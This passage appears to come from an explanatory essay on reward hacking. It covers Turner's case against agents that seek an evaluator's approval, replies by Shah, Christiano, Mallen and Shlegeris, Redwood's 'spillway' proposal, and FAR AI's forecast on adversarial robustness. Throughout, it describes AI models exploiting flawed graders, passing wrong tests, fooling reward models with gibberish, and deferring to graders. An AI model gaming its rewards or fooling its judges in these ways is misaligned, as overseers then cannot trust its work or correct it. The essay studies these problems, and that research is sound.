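All these defences assume that an AI system will try to exploit its judge and that the judge must withstand this. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that this problem comes from a poor design choice. An agent whose goal is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly is looking for the evaluator's mistakes, because a mistake can produce a higher rating than any honest plan. Turner was 95% confident that any such evaluator would have mistakes to find, even for a goal as simple as making diamonds.

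Turner illustrated the alternative with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She might raise a child who wants her to judge that he is working hard, or one who wants to work hard. At first the two behave alike. As the first child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates him more highly when he spends time near the teacher, so he does more of that and works a little less. Eventually he looks for whatever would make her give the highest rating. The second child may be wrong about what hard work requires, but he has no reason to look for ways to fool anyone.

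In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner applies this to training. Developers often assume they need a reward that captures exactly what they want and an agent that pursues only that reward. Turner thinks both steps are unnecessary and extremely hard. Reward shapes how a model thinks as a chisel shapes a statue, and a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. People are the only known minds with human values, and they didn't get those values by learning to maximise a perfect evaluator's verdict. Turner therefore thinks developers should use rewards to make an agent care about diamonds, for example, and would not need an evaluator that withstands a superhuman search.

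### Pressure that doesn't depend on what the agent wants

Rohin Shah replied that the judge's mistakes still matter during training. Suppose a judge sometimes mistakes a picture of a diamond for a diamond. Training will then reward plans that produce pictures, and the agent may come to value pictures. Its developers still don't get diamonds, even though the agent isn't trying to fool anyone. In Shah's view, both designs face the same basic difficulty of telling whether a model's output is really good.

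Christiano also argued that gradient descent should, over time, favour a policy of choosing whatever the model expects to be rewarded over a policy of trying to complete the task. In a model that understands its situation well, the first policy will tend to earn more reward, because the two lead to different behaviour wherever the reward is flawed. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) gives a modern form of this argument, in which a motive gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it leads to is reinforced. Suppose a programming model is rewarded for passing tests and for a reward model's score, and some of the tests are wrong. A model motivated only to write correct programs will fail those tests. A model motivated by reward will pass them, and so will one that seeks reward as a means to a hidden long-term goal, or one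 with a patchwork of habits that happens to fit the scoring.

However, training reinforces only what a model tries. If a game had a glitch worth a million points that required 300 exact moves in a row, a learning program would almost never find it. Mallen and Shlegeris accept this limit. They think many current models finish training without some kinds of reward hacking because they never happened to try them, and that the intended motives may survive because earlier training made them prominent. Developers can also change the training instructions to permit what the reward encourages, so that a model can earn the reward without learning to disobey.

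The recorded cases mostly favour the reply. Training could find the flaw in the judge that led one policy to stop answering questions because the flaw was close to the policy's ordinary behaviour, and the policy didn't need to want approval. Turner had also argued that trained agents probably wouldn't make reward their main goal. The later o3 checkpoints that followed their supposed grader's wishes are evidence against that, though they come from a single training run. But Turner's argument still has some force. Shah allowed that a fairly good judge might be enough to teach an agent decent values, whereas an agent bent on fooling its judge would require a nearly perfect one. Avoiding agents that try to fool their judge would lower the standard the judge has to meet, even if a judge is still needed.

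Redwood Research's newer *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* assumes that training will reward some wrong behaviour and proposes a way to limit the damage. Before reinforcement learning starts, developers would give the model a relatively harmless motive for reward hacking, which would act like the spillway that safely releases excess water from a dam. When the model exploits a flaw, training should strengthen that motive rather than a more dangerous one, such as a wish to deceive. This would protect the model's character, but the model would still fool the judge, and the hacked work would still be bad.

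### FAR AI's forecast and the evidence since

In the 2023 paper *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR AI's researchers gave only a 20% chance that AI systems would become robust before AI transforms the world, even though their standard was low. They would have counted the problem as solved even if attackers could permanently trick AI systems into giving them 10% more in a trade, or briefly divert most of a system's resources, as long as nobody could cause a catastrophe.

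The researchers were pessimistic partly because of the record on image classifiers. Almost ten years of intense research had produced a defence that guaranteed 77.8% accuracy against very slight alterations, while the best unprotected classifier got 91.0% of ordinary pictures right. Against somewhat larger alterations, still invisible to people, the guarantee fell to 54.6%, lower than a famous classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures in 2012. They knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

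Evidence since then gives little reason to raise the 20%. New attackers beat every defence of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues tested in 2024. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward model ranked first on a leading benchmark scored optimised gibberish above GPT-5's answers in 97.6% to 100% of cases, although it gave random gibberish very low scores. In published results, adversarial training has made reward models last for a few times more training steps, but a more determined search could erase that gain. The forecast was about catastrophes, and none of this is direct evidence about them.

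FAR AI's researchers put more hope in methods that stay safe even when some of their parts can be fooled, which they thought few people had worked on. They worried more about flaws in the models that train and check the main system, because those flaws can determine what it becomes. A well-intentioned main system that attackers can exploit worried them less, since it might be able to repair itself.
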